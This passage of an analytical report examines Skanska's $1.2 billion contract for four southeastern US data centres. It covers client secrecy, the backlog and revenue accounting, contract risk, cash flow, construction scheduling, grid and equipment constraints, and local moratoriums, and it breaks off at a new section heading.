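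The client in Georgia is a weaker candidate for the southeastern order, even though Georgia is in the Southeast. Skanska named the state in its Georgia releases but not in its announcement of this order. The Georgia design is also about a fifth larger than the average of the four buildings. Neither point rules the client out, because a client can change its design and its publicity rules.

Skanska described the halls in the 38.4 MW building in Virginia as "colocation" halls, meaning the operator rents them to tenants. At least one of Skanska's existing American clients therefore seems to lease out data centre space, but nothing connects that client to the southeastern order. Neither The Next Web nor Construction Digital names the company behind the order.

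### Why clients withhold their names

Skanska does not name any of the American clients in these announcements, though it has named clients in Finland and the Czech Republic. According to The Next Web, hyperscalers generally require confidentiality. Companies usually arrange this through a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep certain information secret. Skanska has not said whether it signed one for this order.

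Even if the builder keeps the client's name secret, public records can reveal it. Many data centre clients therefore set up a project company, a subsidiary with a neutral name that buys the land, applies for permits and may also sign the building contract. A neighbour who looks up the permit then finds an unfamiliar company name. Some clients also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a site with them.

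The business reasons for secrecy mostly concern land and power. A landowner who learns that one of the world's richest companies wants a field will ask for more money. A competitor who learns of the plan can buy land nearby or apply for power from the same part of the grid, which may not have enough for both. Competitors can also use a name, location and completion date to work out where a company is expanding and how soon. Some operators add that an anonymous building is a less obvious target for attack.

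Several of these reasons lose force once construction begins. By then the client presumably controls the land and has at least applied for power. Disclosing its name can hardly raise the price of land it already owns, but could still reveal plans for a neighbouring plot or another site in the region.

The first argument against secrecy is that it keeps information from people who live nearby. A data centre can affect their electricity supply, their water and the noise around their homes, so they may want to know how its owner has behaved elsewhere. They cannot learn that from the name of a project company with no history. Local officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to answer voters' questions, even while they decide on permits or tax breaks for the project. A company can argue that officials should judge a building by its effects, whoever owns it. That is reasonable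 for noise limits, but less so for promises about jobs or future expansion, because whether those are kept depends on the company.

The number of clients also matters to Skanska's shareholders. If one client placed all four orders with the shared wording, it accounts for $1.91 billion, or 59 percent of the value in the table, and a change in its plans would greatly affect Skanska's American data centre business. If there are four clients, the risk is more spread out. Investors cannot tell from the releases which is the case.

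A client can stay anonymous and still publish the facts that matter most to its neighbours. For the colocation building in Virginia, Skanska gave the floor area, number of storeys and electric capacity without naming the client. If the client for the four southeastern buildings had agreed, Skanska could have done the same there, and the public would at least know how much electricity the buildings are designed to use.

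## How the order becomes backlog, revenue and profit

Skanska accounts for the $1.2 billion order as it would any other building contract, whoever the client is. It counts the full value as order bookings in the quarter it signs the contract. It then holds that value in its backlog and records it as revenue over about two years, as it does the work. Profit is that revenue minus costs, and the cash arrives on a separate schedule.

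### Bookings and backlog

Order bookings depend on what a client has signed for, which can be worth far less than the whole project. In the second quarter of 2026, Skanska became master developer of the $8 billion renovation of Penn Station in New York, but it booked about $70 million from that award, Construction Dive reported. Skanska booked the full $1.2 billion for the southeastern order because the contract covers all four buildings.

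The backlog changes each quarter as follows:

closing backlog = opening backlog + order bookings − construction revenue ± currency effects and other adjustments

The adjustments include contracts that clients cancel or change. The table applies the formula to the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, in billions of kronor. The 2025 figures come from Skanska's *Quarterly Report* (2025). The 2026 bookings and closing backlog come from the Reuters article *Skanska wary of newcomers as AI data centre boom gathers pace* (Gosciak and Calero, 2026), which did not give construction revenue, so the table uses an estimate for that figure.

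| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening backlog | 268.3 | 297.5 |
| Order bookings | +39.9 | +68 |
| Construction revenue | −42.2 | about −42 (estimate) |
| Currency and other adjustments | −1.6 | about +5 (what is left over) |
| Closing backlog | 264.4 | 328.3 |

The revenue estimate is based on construction revenue of SEK 42.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and about SEK 42 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The second figure is inferred from the operating income of SEK 1.8 billion and margin of 4.3 percent in Skanska's *Interim report, second quarter 2026* (2026). If revenue stayed at that level, bookings exceeded it by SEK 26 billion, but the backlog grew by almost SEK 31 billion.

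Exchange rates could explain the other SEK 5 billion. Skanska reports in kronor, so its American backlog is worth more when the dollar rises, even without new orders. If half the opening backlog was in dollars, a rise of a little over 3 percent in the dollar during the quarter would explain the difference. That is plausible, since 58 percent of the second quarter's bookings came from the United States and the dollar rose by roughly 3 percent between 20 August and 5 November. But the backlog depends on the exchange rate at the end of September, and revenue may also have been lower than the estimate.

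Exchange rates can change Skanska's backlog by more than the value of an order this size. Over the 12 months to September 2025, Skanska booked SEK 185.5 billion of work and carried out SEK 174.2 billion, which should have added about SEK 11 billion to the backlog. Instead, the backlog fell from SEK 267.0 billion to SEK 264.4 billion, leaving it about SEK 14 billion lower than those figures imply. That gap is larger than the value of the four data centres, and a stronger krona probably accounts for most of it.

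### The order in dollars and kronor

The value of the southeastern order in kronor has risen since Skanska signed it, although the price in dollars is the same.

| Date | Kronor per dollar | Value of $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2026, from Skanska's announcement | About 9.33 | SEK 11.2 billion |
| 5 November 2026, from Reuters | 9.70 | SEK 11.6 billion |
| 26 November 2026, from Skanska's Georgia announcement | About 10.2 | SEK 12.2 billion |

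The last exchange rate is approximate because Skanska rounded the value of its $275 million Georgia contract to SEK 2.8 billion. Even so, the order's value in kronor rose on paper by about SEK 1 billion in three months.

This gain does little for Skanska's profit. The company will presumably pay most of its workers, subcontractors and suppliers for the job in dollars, so its costs in kronor rise along with the price, and its percentage margin hardly changes. The profit is worth more in kronor, but it is a small part of the contract.

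### The order's weight in the third quarter

The SEK 11.2 billion order for the four data centres made up 16.5 percent of the quarter's bookings. It was equal to 3.4 percent of the closing backlog, or slightly less if Skanska had already done some of the work by the end of September.

Bookings in the third quarter of 2026 rose 70 percent from SEK 39.9 billion a year earlier. Without this order they would have been SEK 56.8 billion, an increase of 42 percent. The growth also looks larger because the third quarter of 2025 was weak. Bookings were 34 percent higher than the SEK 50.8 billion of the third quarter of 2024, or 12 percent higher without the order.

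The order is very large even for Skanska. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Skanska listed five major contracts: two highways, a bridge, airport roadways and a power generation facility. Together they were worth SEK 10.7 billion, less than this order.

The order also changed the mix of work in the backlog. Data centres made up about 10 percent of the backlog in July 2026, according to Pontus Winqvist, Skanska's chief financial officer. That was roughly SEK 30 billion, so the southeastern order added more than a third to the data centre backlog. If Skanska's other data centre work stayed level over the summer, data centres' share of the total rose to between 12 and 13 percent by the end of September.

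After bookings reached a record SEK 68.0 billion in the second quarter, Winqvist told Construction Dive that "you can't build a trend on one quarter" and that orders could be a little lumpy. Bookings set another record the next quarter, according to *Skanska reports record order intake 2 quarters in a row* (Phillips, 2026).

The second record depended on the southeastern order. Bookings in both quarters round to SEK 68 billion. If the client had signed for the four data centres in October instead of August, third-quarter bookings would still have been good, but about SEK 11 billion lower than in the spring, which illustrates the lumpiness Winqvist described.

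The recent figures are uneven in other ways too. The first-quarter numbers come from Skanska's *Interim report, first quarter 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Order bookings | Book-to-build ratio, 12 months | Construction operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | SEK 39.9 billion | 106% | 4.2% |
| First quarter 2026 | SEK 37.6 billion | 107% | 3.0% |
| Second quarter 2026 | SEK 68.0 billion | 114% | 4.3% |
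| Third quarter 2026 | SEK 68 billion | About 130% (estimate) | 5% |

The book-to-build ratio is order bookings divided by construction revenue. Skanska calculates it over 12 months, which smooths out single large orders. In the year to September 2025, bookings of SEK 185.5 billion and revenue of SEK 174.2 billion gave a ratio of 106 percent. The backlog tends to grow when the ratio is above 100 percent, though currency movements can reverse this, as they did that year.

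Chief executive Anders Danielsson recommended in November 2025 looking at bookings over 12 months because they can vary so much between quarters, Construction Dive reported. Bookings had fallen 21 percent in the quarter he was presenting, so the advice suited him, but it is equally sound after a strong quarter.

The ratio of 12-month bookings to revenue for September 2026 can be estimated from the backlog. In July, Skanska's backlog of SEK 297.5 billion equalled 21 months of work, which implies construction revenue of about SEK 170 billion a year. Replacing the weak third quarter of 2025 with the strong one of 2026 adds SEK 28 billion to the 12-month bookings and raises the ratio from 114 to about 130 percent. The southeastern order accounts for 6 or 7 percentage points of that increase. At the same pace of work, the backlog of SEK 328.3 billion would last about 23 months, with the four data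 centres making up less than one month.

### Whether auditors check order bookings

A full audit covers a company's annual financial statements. For a quarterly report, an auditor does at most a review, which mainly involves questioning management and checking that the figures make sense together. The Next Web considered the booking the most important detail in the announcement because "order bookings are audited and press releases are not", which overstates how closely auditors check quarterly figures.

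Order bookings are not a line in the financial statements, and IFRS, the international accounting standards Skanska follows, do not define them. The closest audited figure is the revenue a company still expects from contracts already signed, which it must disclose in the notes to its annual accounts. At the end of 2026, that total should include the unfinished part of the southeastern order, but outsiders will not be able to tell how much of the total it makes up.

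The Next Web still has a point, because Skanska publishes its interim reports under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, and false figures could have legal consequences. Gosciak and Calero also reported that the third-quarter orders included the SEK 11.2 billion contract, so Skanska booked it when it said it would. But the booking and the press release both come from Skanska and describe the same signed contract, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

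### How work becomes revenue

A builder that waited until 2028 to record its revenue would show two years of costs followed by one enormous sale. Under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, builders therefore record revenue gradually if the client controls the building while it goes up, as is usual when the client owns the land. Most measure progress by cost:

revenue to date = contract price × costs to date / expected total costs

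Suppose Skanska expects the four data centres to cost it $1,104 million. That would leave a gross profit of $96 million, or 8 percent of the price, the same margin its construction business earned in the third quarter of 2025. Once Skanska had spent half the expected cost, $552 million, it would have recorded half the price, $600 million, as revenue. Its gross profit to that point would be $48 million.

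Now suppose the price is fixed and Skanska discovers that the job will cost $46 million more than planned, or $1,150 million in total. The $552 million it has spent is now only 48 percent of the expected cost, so revenue to date falls to $576 million and gross profit to $24 million. Skanska has to reverse half the profit it has already reported. Revenue from a building contract therefore depends partly on a forecast of what the remaining work will cost, and errors in that forecast make the accounts less accurate.

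Expensive machinery complicates the calculation. If Skanska buys $100 million worth of generators and they arrive before anyone can install them, its costs jump but the building is no closer to completion. IFRS 15 can then require Skanska to record revenue equal to what it paid for the generators, and no profit on them until later. If the client buys the generators itself, Skanska largely avoids this problem but records no revenue from them.

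The simplest forecast spreads the $1.2 billion evenly over eight quarters, which gives revenue of $150 million a quarter, or about SEK 1.5 billion. That would be 3 to 4 percent of Skanska's construction revenue. This is only an illustration, because building work rarely proceeds at an even pace. It starts slowly with the ground and foundations, peaks when many trades are working inside at once, and slows during testing. If half the revenue came in the three busiest quarters, they would average $200 million each and the other five $120 million.

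### What the order might earn

Skanska has not disclosed a margin for the contract, so any profit figure is also an illustration. At an operating margin of 4 to 5 percent, close to what the construction business has earned recently, the order would produce $48 million to $60 million in operating profit over its life. That is about SEK 470 million to SEK 580 million at the November exchange rate.

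The operating margin is lower than the gross margin because it is calculated after selling and administrative costs. In the third quarter of 2025, these costs were 3.9 percent of construction revenue and reduced the gross margin of 8.0 percent to an operating margin of 4.2 percent, after rounding. In the example above, the $46 million overrun, just over 4 percent of the planned cost, would have removed nearly all the operating profit.

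Spread evenly, the order would earn $6 million to $7.5 million a quarter, or 3 to 4 percent of the construction business's operating income in the second quarter of 2026. The whole group earned SEK 1.27 billion in the third quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Skanska AB Q3 Income Climbs* (2026). Losses in Skanska's property business can quickly offset a profit of this size. In the second quarter, the group wrote down the value of its American commercial properties by SEK 0.5 billion, about as much as the four data centres might earn in two years.

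The profit may also come late. If a project nears its end without using up its contingencies, the builder lowers the expected cost, and the formula immediately raises the profit recorded on work already done. This probably explains why large projects nearing completion helped to raise Skanska's construction margin to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from 4.2 percent a year earlier. The southeastern order had barely begun, so it can have contributed very little to that margin. If it goes well, its most profitable quarters may be in 2028.

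### Who pays when costs rise

The type of contract decides how much of a cost increase reaches Skanska. American building contracts mostly follow one of three models.

Under a fixed-price contract, the builder pays for overruns and keeps any savings. The client may still pay more if it changes the design or if the contract adjusts the price for something specific, such as steel. Under a cost-plus contract, the client repays the builder's costs and adds a fee. This gives the builder less reason to save money, so clients usually insist on seeing the invoices. A guaranteed-maximum contract is a cost-plus contract in which the client repays costs only up to an agreed total, and the builder pays for anything above it. If the job costs less than that total, the client keeps the savings or shares them with the builder.

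The table continues the example, with a planned cost of $1,104 million and a fee or gross profit of $96 million. It assumes that the guaranteed-maximum contract has a ceiling of $1,220 million and that the client keeps any saving under it.

| Contract | Costs rise by $46 million: client pays | Builder's gross profit | Costs fall by $46 million: client pays | Builder's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
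| Fixed price | $1,200 million | $50 million | $1,200 million | $142 million |
| Cost-plus, set fee | $1,246 million | $96 million | $1,154 million | $96 million |
| Guaranteed maximum | $1,220 million | $70 million | $1,154 million | $96 million |

Guaranteed-maximum contracts are common for large private buildings in the United States, especially when work starts before the design is complete. If the southeastern contract is one of them, $1.2 billion may be the maximum price, and Skanska's revenue could be lower than that even if the project goes well.

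When Skanska signed, the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices and with them the cost of building materials. Construction Dive reported that material costs fell in June 2026 and began to rise again in July. Winqvist said Skanska tries to prepare its bids so that it is not exposed to fuel or other items that the crisis could make much more expensive. A builder can do this by writing price adjustments into the contract or by getting fixed prices from its subcontractors before it commits to the client. The second method passes the risk to smaller companies, which may not be able to bear it.

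Danielsson told Reuters in November that cost inflation had been "quite big", especially in the United States. He said Skanska had passed substantial increases on to its customers and that none had cancelled a project. He added, "We don't see any pressure on our side on the margins."

The 5 percent margin is consistent with this but is weak support for it. Much of the improvement came from projects that were almost finished, and Skanska probably agreed their prices a year or more earlier. The improvement shows that Skanska estimated those jobs well, but whether it has priced its 2026 contracts equally well will become clear only as the work proceeds. Danielsson was also speaking about the whole company. He may have meant that clients repay higher costs on existing jobs, or that Skanska charges more for new ones. Only repayment by clients would protect Skanska if prices rise after it signs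 a contract like this one.

### When the cash arrives

Cash flow can fall sharply even when profit rises. In the third quarter of 2025, Skanska's operating income was SEK 1.4 billion, but its operations brought in SEK 40 million in cash. A year earlier, operating income was slightly lower, but operating cash flow was SEK 6.2 billion. According to the *Quarterly Report*, one reason for the drop was that clients had made advance payments in the early stages of projects in 2024.

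Builders usually bill their clients every month for the work done and pay subcontractors some weeks later. If the client also pays part of the price in advance, the builder can hold a large amount of other people's money throughout the job. Skanska calls this free working capital, which is roughly what it has received early or has yet to pay, minus what clients owe it. In construction it came to SEK 30.1 billion in September 2025. The average over the preceding 12 months equalled 18.2 percent of a year's revenue.

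If the southeastern order matched that average, Skanska would hold roughly $110 million on yearly revenue of about $600 million. At an assumed 4 percent interest, that money would earn more than $4 million a year, on top of an operating profit of $24 million to $30 million. The actual amount depends on payment terms that Skanska has not published, and a client awarding four buildings could have bargained hard over them.

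American clients also commonly hold back part of each payment, often 5 to 10 percent, until the building is complete. On a $1.2 billion contract, 5 percent is $60 million, which equals Skanska's entire profit on the job at a 5 percent margin. Builders normally hold back a similar share from their subcontractors, so Skanska would not have to cover the whole amount itself. But if the client disputed in 2028 whether the buildings were complete, Skanska could have recorded nearly all its profit and still be waiting for the money.

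## Building in the southeastern United States until 2028

Skanska plans to build the four data centres in eight quarters, from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2028. It planned six quarters for a single building under its $263 million contract of December 2025, which it described in nearly the same words. Building four one after another at that pace would take six years, so Skanska must intend to work on several at once. The extra half-year probably lets crews move from building to building, with one team pouring the second building's foundations while another puts up the first building's steel.

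The one-building data centre that Skanska began in Georgia in March 2026 will also take about two years, including site work. If Skanska also has to prepare the land for the four southeastern buildings, their schedule is tight by comparison.

### From permits to handover

The dates in the table illustrate how the steps could fit into Skanska's eight quarters, assuming that work began in September 2026 and ends in August 2028. The steps overlap because the four buildings would be at different stages.

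| Step | Possible dates | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Mostly before September 2026 | Client and local government |
| Site work | September 2026 to February 2027 | Skanska, or another builder the client has hired |
| Foundations and shell | November 2026 to October 2027 | Skanska |
| Electrical and cooling installation | June 2027 to April 2028 | Skanska, and the client for any equipment it buys |
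| Grid connection | In parallel, ready by early 2028 | Power utility and client |
| Testing | January to July 2028 | Skanska, client and power utility |
| Handover | One building at a time, until August 2028 | Skanska and client |

The client, or a developer working for it, first needs approval to use the land for a data centre. This may require a change in zoning, the local rules on what owners can build where. Officials then check the drawings and issue building permits, and the backup generators usually need an air quality permit. Skanska announced the contract less than six weeks before the latest possible start date, so the client probably already had at least its first permits.

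Skanska has the most control over the foundations and shell, but it still needs final drawings from the client, because a late change to the cooling system can move pipes that run under the floor. Once the roof and walls keep out the rain, electricians and pipefitters can start inside. Their work takes the longest and depends on equipment ordered long before it starts.

The grid connection proceeds separately. The client applies for it and usually pays part of the cost. The power utility studies whether its network can carry the extra load, then designs and builds the line and any substation. Skanska can do little to speed this up. Connecting a large data centre to power typically takes more than a year after it has its permits, according to Latitude Media, an energy news site.

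Testing begins with single machines and ends with the whole building under load. The racks are still empty, so the testers bring in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power as the computers would. Generators can supply many of these tests, but a full version of the most important one needs a working grid connection, because it cuts off the grid to check that the batteries and generators take over.

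A late step delays the handover only if other work has to wait for it. If the roof is a month late, everything inside may be a month late, but late office carpets would probably not delay the handover. Builders call the chain of steps that determines the finish date the critical path. In a data centre, the large electrical equipment and the grid connection are the most likely to be on it.

### Why clients build in the Southeast

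ConstructConnect reported that data centre construction spending in the United States reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion spent in all of 2025. Over 75 percent of the construction starts planned for the rest of 2026 were in the Southeast, which ConstructConnect attributes to access to power and water. That share is surprisingly high, since Texas and Ohio are also building heavily. A few very large projects could account for it, and not all of them will go ahead.

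Skanska has not disclosed the state, so this section uses Georgia, North Carolina and Virginia only as examples of conditions in the region. Georgia has the most construction. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, in capacity under construction, according to CBRE's press release *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026).

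| First half of 2026 | Atlanta | Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 1,803 MW | 4,497 MW |
| Available capacity | 29.5 MW | 10.8 MW |
| Under construction | 2,882 MW | 2,420 MW |
| Growth in construction over a year | 52% | 17% |

Atlanta is building 1.6 times as much data centre capacity as it already has. The true figure is higher, because CBRE mostly leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use (Hansen, 2026, *Georgia has no peers for data center construction*).

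CBRE attributes the slower growth in Northern Virginia to a lack of land and difficulties with permits. Clients who can't find space there may still find some in Atlanta, the trade publication Channel Dive reported, citing a CBRE researcher. But Atlanta is filling up too, and CBRE has noticed users moving on to rural parts of Georgia in search of larger sites and more power.

Rural sites matter because a data centre needs far more land than its floor area. If Skanska's four buildings all had one storey, they would cover about 19 acres. A Microsoft data centre project in Union City, Georgia, occupies 136 acres (Hansen, 2026, *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*). The rest of such a site is used for roads, drainage, electrical equipment, later buildings and a strip of land to shield neighbours from noise. The Southeast is also fairly cheap to build in, at least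 judging by the costs per megawatt in Atlanta and Charlotte.

Tax exemptions can save a client as much as cheap construction does. Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centres total more than $2.5 billion, according to the newspaper series that Hansen lists. The savings are large because the exemption can cover computers, which a data centre replaces every few years. At JLL's upper figure for AI, the computers for a 100 MW site cost $2.5 billion. If the client would otherwise pay 7 percent sales tax, the exemption saves it $175 million, slightly more than the shell of a $1.2 billion project would cost. Many Georgia communities offer property tax breaks as well.

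Other taxes, however, have begun to raise the cost of running data centres. On 1 July 2026, Virginia introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on large electricity users, CBRE reported. A site drawing 100 MW around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year. Florida is among the states that have approved similar charges.

North Carolina has at least 93 data centres, and companies have announced more than 20 new projects there since the start of 2025, according to *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026). *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that JLL counts the Carolinas among the energy-rich and "build-friendly" markets that have attracted heavy investment. Dozens of local governments in North Carolina had by then paused new data centres, so "build-friendly" was already somewhat out of date.

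### The grid connection

Mike Lash, an executive at CBRE, told Hansen that power was the "only limitation" on construction in Atlanta. CBRE's own report, however, gives local opposition equal weight. It also finds that American demand is growing much faster than utilities can build transmission lines. New high-voltage lines need wider corridors and agreements with many landowners. Planning and zoning can delay even the last stretch to a site.

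A CBRE researcher says in WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more* that developers used to build next to an existing substation, but that a customer asking for 500 MW or more needs one on its own site, which lengthens the schedule. Skanska's four buildings are well below that level, at an estimated 100 to 200 MW in total. Four separate sites of 25 to 50 MW each would be even easier to connect, but the client would then depend on up to four connections and perhaps more than one utility.

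If the buildings are finished in August 2028 but the utility needs another six months to supply power, what happens next depends on how the contract defines completion. If the systems only have to pass their tests on generators and load banks, Skanska can hand over the buildings, collect the money the client has held back and leave. The client then has four data centres it cannot use, and must keep the machinery in working order and the batteries charged while the warranties run down. Any computers it has already bought go out of date in storage.

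If completion requires tests on grid power, Skanska has to wait too. Turner & Townsend's percentages imply that the builder's fees and site running costs average about $5 million a month over the whole job. A small team waiting for power would cost less, perhaps $2 million a month. Over six months that would be $12 million, or 20 to 25 percent of the operating profit the order might earn. A builder can normally claim extra time when the utility is late, since the connection is the client's task, but whether it can also recover the cost of waiting depends on the contract.

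The client could also install temporary power. CBRE reports that "bridging power", usually from on-site generators or gas turbines, is becoming more common where utilities miss their dates. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) reports that the data centre company Serverfarm has proposed bringing its own fleet of generators to Covington, Georgia. Temporary power would get some of the halls running, but it needs fuel and permits, and it would probably increase opposition from neighbours who already dislike the project.

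### Transformers and switchgear

The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, citing Bloomberg and the research firm Sightline Climate, reported that transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years. The wait is normally longest for the largest units, such as those in substations, and shorter for the smaller ones used inside the building.

Even at the old delivery times, a transformer ordered on 20 August 2026 would arrive between August 2028 and February 2029, after the buildings are due to be complete. With a five-year wait, it would arrive in August 2031. The client has therefore probably ordered or reserved its largest transformers already, unless it has found a much faster supplier or the utility is providing them. This is another reason to suspect that the $1.2 billion excludes some of the electrical equipment.

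Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that switchgear and batteries are also scarce, and that utilities need much of the same equipment to expand the grid. A client that has all its own transformers could still have to wait for the utility to get one for its substation.

Equipment shortages also affect data centres that are already open. CBRE found that preparing space for tenants who need more power for their racks now takes several months instead of weeks, and that converting to liquid cooling can cause delays of more than six months. Manufacturers are expanding in response. They leased 28 percent more large industrial space in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with makers of data centre and technology components taking the largest share. Leased factories still have to be equipped and staffed, so the added capacity may come too late for buildings that need their switchgear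 in 2027.

If equipment for the southeastern order arrives late, Skanska can install the first switchgear to arrive in whichever of the four buildings is furthest along and let the others wait. The client might then get one or two data centres on time and the rest months later. Skanska would probably have to bring electricians back for the last buildings. If the client had bought the late equipment itself, it would probably pay at least part of that cost.

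### Electricians and other workers

T5's construction chief told Hansen that the developer had about 1,200 tradespeople on site each day at a new data centre in Lithia Springs, Georgia. Skanska has to compete for workers with projects like that one. Electricians matter most, since electrical work and equipment make up about half the cost of a typical data centre.

In a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, about 58 percent of respondents said data centres had increased the competition for workers. Nearly half felt pressure to raise wages. Only six respondents were from Georgia, and two of them agreed, according to Hansen's article on the survey. That sample is too small to show anything about the state, so only the national result is useful. The survey also covers construction workers in general, so it doesn't measure the shortage of electricians.

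Training more people takes years, and data centres are a hard place for new workers to start. Boyd Worsham, who heads a construction training organisation that helped with the survey, told Hansen that he finds the sites overwhelming even after 45 years in the industry.

A shortage of workers would probably raise Skanska's costs before it delayed completion, because a builder can often make up lost time by paying for overtime and raising wages. If site wages made up 30 percent of the planned cost of $1,104 million in the earlier example and rose 10 percent more than expected, the job would cost $33 million more. That is over half the operating profit the order might earn, though subcontractors or the client may bear much of the increase. Overtime has limits, however, because tired electricians make mistakes that prolong testing.

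### Moratoriums and ballot measures

Only 14 percent of Americans support data centre development in their own community, according to JLL's figures in Steele. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. A moratorium, a temporary stop to new approvals, gives a local government time to write rules for buildings its zoning code was not written to cover.

In July 2026, New York became the first state to ban new permits for data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on large ones by executive order, Construction Dive reported. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC. Opponents of data centres won all but one. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*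 that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ruddock (2026) describes the same outcome in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, but counts 13 states, perhaps because she includes other kinds of measures.

Few of these votes took place in the Southeast. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell lists one in Florida, where a community banned new data centres, and Georgia had none. In Georgia and North Carolina, city councils and county commissions have imposed most of the restrictions.

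North Carolina's local moratoriums on data centres vary widely in length. Charlotte's council approved 150 days in June, which would have expired in early November unless the city extended it. Durham County chose nine months (Michaels and Chen, 2026, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*), and Surry County chose two years (Diaz, 2026, *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*). A developer still working on its design can tolerate a 150-day pause, but two years is as long as Skanska's entire construction period.

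A single project prompted the pauses on new data centres on the Georgia coast. On 22 July, OpenAI announced a $20 billion data centre campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, after requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. The secrecy added to the anger, according to Van Brimmer's *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (2026). Savannah then proposed a 155-day pause. The city approved it and surrounding Chatham County moved to do the same, according to Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026). AJC's *Data centers in Georgia* reports that an environmental law group has also sued over the project.

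Savannah's pause targets projects of at least 10 MW and 200,000 square feet. Skanska's four buildings average 202,000 square feet and, by the cost estimate, 25 MW or more. They are therefore about the size the pause targets, though nothing suggests that they are in Savannah. Several Ohio towns set their limit at 25 MW, which the average building may exceed.

Local governments have taken different approaches. Bulloch County, also in Georgia, has a moratorium until 31 December 2026, but its commissioners voted 4–3 against a lasting ban, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026).

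The elections may matter more at state level. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in data centre construction, and Democrats have gained control of the commission that regulates the state's electricity companies, as Ruddock reports. A pause would affect buildings already under way only if it halted construction itself, not just new permits, and that would be much harder to defend in court. Georgia's Republican lawmakers have blocked attempts two years in a row to pause the tax breaks, so the governor may not get everything she campaigned on.

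### Whether bans affect the builder

In July, Construction Dive asked Skanska's finance chief, Pontus Winqvist, about New York's moratorium and the possibility that other states would follow. He was not concerned, because "we are not developing any data centers. We are doing the construction for others." In his view, planning and permit problems affect clients more than builders.

He is mostly right about work that has a contract and all its permits. New York's ban applies to new permits. The pause in Cherokee County, near Atlanta, covers applications to build, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). American law also generally protects an owner who has a valid permit and has already started building, though the details differ by state.

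Yadkin County, North Carolina, paused new data centres for two years, but two projects in the town of Yadkinville are going ahead, according to *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* (Laissle, 2026). The projects may already have been approved, or the county's pause may not apply inside the town.

A signed building contract does not protect a project from a ban if a permit is missing. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86 percent to 14, and the ban applied to at least one project that was almost ready to start, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Skanska's client could face a similar risk if it has permits for only the first buildings. If a ban stopped two of the four, Skanska would lose up to $600 million of its backlog and possibly $24 million to $30 million in operating profit. The client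 would normally pay for work already done, and it would be left with land it could not use as planned, so Winqvist's comparison would still hold.

Skanska announced $3.24 billion in American data centre contracts between November 2025 and November 2026. Long pauses in permitting, if they spread to enough places, would leave it fewer such contracts to bid on in future. Skanska can adapt more easily than its clients, since it owns none of the land and can follow them to another county or move its managers to hospital projects. But if many clients have to move at once, they will compete for the places that still allow data centres, and some projects will never start.

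Winqvist also pointed to a strong pipeline of coming projects. This suggests that orders will hold up for a while, but it is poor evidence of how moratoriums will affect them, because a client usually secures land and permits well before it hires a builder for the main work. The contracts of 2026 therefore reflect approvals from earlier years. The same applies to the $275 million Georgia award that Skanska announced three weeks after the November elections. If the moratoriums of 2026 reduce Skanska's bookings, the drop will probably appear in 2027 or later.

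### How many projects run late

Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centres due to open that year would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) adds that some may never open. Sightline counted 140 projects worldwide, totalling 16 GW, and named power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as the main causes of delay. In 2025, 26 percent of 110 projects were late and another 10 percent quietly changed their opening dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

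Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that close to half of the US data centres planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. The figure combines delays and cancellations, although the builder of a data centre that opens six months late still gets paid, while a cancelled project may never have had a builder.

Latitude Media reported that only 5 GW of the 16 GW was under construction in February, which explains much of the expected delay. Skanska needs a year and a half for a single building, so a large project that had not started construction by then had almost no chance of opening in 2026. On that basis, even the 50 percent estimate looks optimistic, unless a few very large projects accounted for the unstarted capacity.

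Capacity under construction in the eight largest North American data centre markets rose to a record 7,481 MW by mid-2026, according to CBRE, after power problems slowed activity in late 2025. More projects were moving from planning into construction, although a shortage of power was delaying their completion.

The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate for Skanska's order. If each of the four buildings had a 26 percent chance of opening late, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one late building would be:

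1 − 0.74⁴ = about 70 percent

If all four share a site and a grid connection, they will tend to be late together, and the chance of a delay could be as low as 26 percent. It may be lower still because the buildings had a builder and a start date two years ahead, which many of Sightline's projects lacked. These percentages are also based on opening dates, and Skanska can finish on time even if the client opens late.

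## Who pays for the buildings and whether demand will last

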